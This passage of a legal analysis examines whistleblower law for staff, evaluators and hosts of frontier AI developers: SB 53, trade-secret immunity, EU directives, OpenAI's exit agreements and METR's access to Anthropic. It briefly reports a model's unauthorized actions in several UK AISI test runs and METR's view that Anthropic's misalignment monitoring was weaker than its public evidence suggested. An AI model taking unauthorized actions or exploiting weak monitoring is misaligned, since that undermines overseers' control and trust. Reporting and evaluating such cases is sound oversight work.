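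### Legal protection for whistleblowers

An employee has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and seldom has a personal duty to report anything to the government, but several laws protect some people who choose to speak.

| Law | Who can rely on it | Who may receive the information | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
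| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues | A violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5 | Anyone sued over a trade secret | Anyone | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others who learn something through work | The employer or a public authority, and in limited cases the public | A breach of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act |
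| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | A security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a serious danger to the public |

Congress enacted section 1833(b) in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law, so an engineer could show an official a secret network map to prove that her employer had lied about its security. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court filings made under seal. But a disclosure to an official must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so disclosing evidence of a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. The immunity does not excuse hacking into files, does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, and does not stop the employer from firing the engineer.

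Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from the person who signed the agreement.

Immunity also does not necessarily end a lawsuit early. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts needed to support that defense. A whistleblower may therefore have to pay for months of litigation before the immunity helps her.

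SB 53 goes further by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees or to use contracts and policies that silence them. To be protected, a report must concern either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold for casualties or damage, or a violation of the act itself, which will often be easier to show. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the first ground much more broadly, as a danger to public health or safety.

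The definition covers only an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." An engineer who guards the weights should qualify, but a salesperson who overhears that someone has stolen them would not. It is doubtful whether contractors and former employees qualify, because the definition mentions only employees.

The permitted recipients do not include journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' own incident reports. An employee who wrote to the office would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers all employees who report suspected violations to a government agency, but it does not apply when an employer acts against someone who breached the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's protection has no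 such exception, which makes it much more useful to someone reporting on the security of weights.

If an employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstating her, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The developer cannot suspend that order by appealing. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to the employee who made the disclosure, and report quarterly to officers and directors other than those she has accused.

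New York's RAISE Act contains nothing similar. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version left out whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. Employees in New York can still use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports to public bodies about violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers former employees and independent contractors.

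European law allows disclosure to a wider audience. Under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a court must reject a company's claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The article does not limit the audience, so it can protect a disclosure to a newspaper. "Wrongdoing" may also include conduct that no statute forbids. But the article is a defense only against trade-secret claims.

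The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive also protects jobs. An employee who has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true can report it directly to an authority. She can go public if the authority fails to act within three months, or six in some cases, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. No contract can waive these rights, and a disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful under trade-secret law. The directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. But it will probably do little for an engineer who works in San Francisco, because a European authority could receive her report but could not easily get her job back.

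US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The bill has not passed, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. It would protect reports of any security lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI technology, including by theft. An engineer could then report poorly protected weights without having to identify a law her employer had broken.

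### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Employees who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

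OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms and released most former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticize was mutual.

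A non-disparagement agreement restricts more than an ordinary NDA, because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. A company does not need one to protect its trade secrets. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to give up such agreements. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

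The following month, The Washington Post reported a complaint to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower awards. If so, the agreements probably violated an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency's staff. The rule also applies to private companies. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

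SB 53 would not have prevented most of this dispute. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general or the other listed recipients, but not promises never to criticize the company in public. A developer could ask a departing researcher to sign such a promise as long as the promise made an exception for protected disclosures.

### An employee reports weak security

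Suppose a security engineer at a large developer in San Francisco discovers that a single account can copy the model weights, although the developer's published framework requires two people to approve every copy. Her manager tells her to leave the matter alone, and she wants to report it to the attorney general.

The framework makes her case much easier because failing to comply with it violates SB 53, while weak protection alone does not. She is almost certainly a covered employee because she is responsible for managing the risk of theft. The developer could neither enforce her confidentiality agreement to stop the report nor punish her for making it.

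If the framework's only promise was "appropriate controls", she would have to argue that the faulty account posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That might be possible for a model with strong hacking abilities. For an ordinary model, she could describe how a thief might take the weights but would struggle to explain how the theft might then lead to more than 50 deaths.

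Section 1833(b) protects her from a trade-secret claim if she describes the account and hands over records that she sees in her normal work, as long as she does so in confidence. Copying the weights to a drive to prove that it is possible would be a serious mistake, because she could lose the drive and cause the leak she was warning about, and the attorney general does not need the file.

The employee's report would get the same confidentiality as a developer's incident report. From January 2027, the attorney general must also produce a yearly account of such reports that does not identify the companies or employees.

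In 2024, OpenAI had a dispute of this kind with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo to the board arguing that the company protected its weights and algorithms very poorly against foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in April for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that the company had told him his memo was part of the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

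SB 53, which did not exist then, would treat the two disclosures differently. It protects a covered employee who raises a qualifying concern with people with authority over her, which should include the board. It does not protect showing a document to outside researchers, even if the employee has edited it carefully.

### An evaluator finds a danger

An outside evaluator has weaker rights than the developer's own staff. Suppose an evaluator under an NDA finds that an unreleased model will help a novice make a dangerous virus, but the developer still plans to release the model next week. SB 53 does not require the evaluator to report this, because the evaluator is not a frontier developer and nobody has been hurt. The NDA's exception for disclosures required by law therefore does not apply. SB 53's whistleblower protections were written for developers' employees and probably do not cover the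 evaluator's staff.

The evaluator could cite *Lachman*, but the surveyors in that case had uncovered a theft, whereas releasing a dangerous model may be reckless without being illegal. If the developer publishes a report claiming that outside testers found no serious risk, the evaluator's staff could report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the attorney general in confidence, because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1833(b) would protect them as individuals from a trade-secret claim, but it may not protect them from a suit over the NDA, and its wording does not cover the evaluator as an organization.

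For most findings, then, the evaluator can publish only what its contract allows. METR's work with Anthropic in the fall of 2026 shows how much those terms can vary. Anthropic completed a risk report in August and published a redacted version as *Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the internal version of the section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

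METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also wrote that examples left out of the public version had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

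Anthropic allowed METR to publish this important warning, but the public cannot judge the withheld examples. A reader of the public risk report alone would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did, so the redactions made Anthropic's safeguards look stronger. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, since examples of failed monitoring could help an attacker. Still, when the withheld evidence is less favorable than the published evidence, a company should say so in its own report instead of leaving that to an evaluator whose review it could have vetoed.

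Anthropic had already agreed to better terms for later work. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms. Six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

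The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing something sensitive.

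On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator can thus publish an unwelcome conclusion even when the company keeps much of the evidence secret. The right to describe the redactions matters almost as much as the loss of the veto, because it lets readers see how much they are relying on METR's word.

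Some assessments have involved less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings about Mythos 5's unauthorized actions, which occurred in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's later investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

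Evaluators also have to keep secrets well enough for developers to trust them. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (*How we protect confidential information* (2026)). This reduces leaks, but it also leaves very few people able to notice a danger and press for a warning.

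*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish summaries about the models they use internally and give more sensitive details to third parties under NDAs or to regulators in confidential reports. Either confidential route can protect trade secrets, but in an emergency a regulator may have the power to act on what it learns, while an evaluator under an ordinary NDA can only try to persuade the developer.

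An NDA could avoid this conflict by letting the evaluator report a severe danger to a named government body, such as CAISI, after giving the developer perhaps two days to respond. Developers might object that early results are often wrong and that they would share less with an evaluator who could go to the authorities. The two days would give them time to correct a mistake, and the officials would have their own duty of confidentiality. The evaluator could explain the danger without disclosing any weights.

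### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An employee can also get into trouble for talking to an evaluator her company invited in. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said they had mishandled the information "outside established company procedures".

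The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the breach of Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports that the three also feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

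OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The two accounts may also be partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but not to share a particular document, or could have used a channel OpenAI had not approved.

SB 53 would probably not protect the disclosures to METR, even if all three researchers were covered employees, because an outside evaluator is not a permitted recipient. Section 1833(b) does not cover the disclosures either, since METR is neither a government official nor the researchers' lawyer. Their best argument would be that OpenAI had authorized them to share the information, in which case they did not breach confidentiality. If they had first raised a qualifying danger with their managers, SB 53 could protect them from being fired for raising it, and OpenAI might have to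 prove that it actually fired them for mishandling information.

A developer could prevent much of this uncertainty by telling its staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator and through which channels. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. That instruction should protect an employee who reveals too much when answering a question, but probably not one who emails a confidential file to METR's outside office.

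### A cloud host discovers a breach

Suppose a cloud company notices that an intruder has copied a developer's weights from its servers. The hosting contract requires the company to warn the developer within hours and forbids it from disclosing the developer's confidential information to anyone else. The company should warn the developer first, because the developer's own deadlines may depend on when it learns of the theft. The company may also be able to go to the authorities, depending on where it operates and what it would tell them.

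In Europe, a cloud provider that has agreed to keep a customer's information confidential would probably still have to report the theft of that customer's model weights. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires cloud providers to give national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month later. Under the Commission's rules for cloud companies, an incident can be significant if a suspected malicious attack compromises the confidentiality of data they store. The theft of stored weights fits that description whether or not anyone gets hurt, and the contract cannot prevent the report.

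American law requires less. State breach-notification laws mostly cover personal information, not model weights. A publicly traded host would have to inform investors if the breach was material to its own business, as it might be if other developers began moving their models elsewhere. It could describe the incident without naming the developer, although investors might guess which one it was.

If neither rule applies, a report to the FBI is voluntary and the usual exception in the contract does not cover it. The host could still report facts about its own systems, such as the intruder's internet addresses, the stolen passwords and the time of the attack. A broad NDA might treat even the existence of the breach as confidential, but a developer that sued its host for reporting the breach to law enforcement would have a weak case and would damage its own reputation. The more realistic danger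 is that the thief makes more copies while the host's lawyers spend several days discussing the contract. A hosting agreement should therefore let the host contact law enforcement immediately, without the developer's consent.

An engineer at the host may have more protection than the host itself if her employer also develops frontier models. Google, for example, hosts Claude and trains Gemini. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier developer's "storage" of a model and does not require the developer to have built that model. A Google engineer responsible for preventing thefts of weights could therefore argue that the act protects her if she reports a catastrophic danger from the way Google stores Claude. An engineer doing the same job at a company that only rents out servers could not make that argument, because her employer is not a frontier developer.
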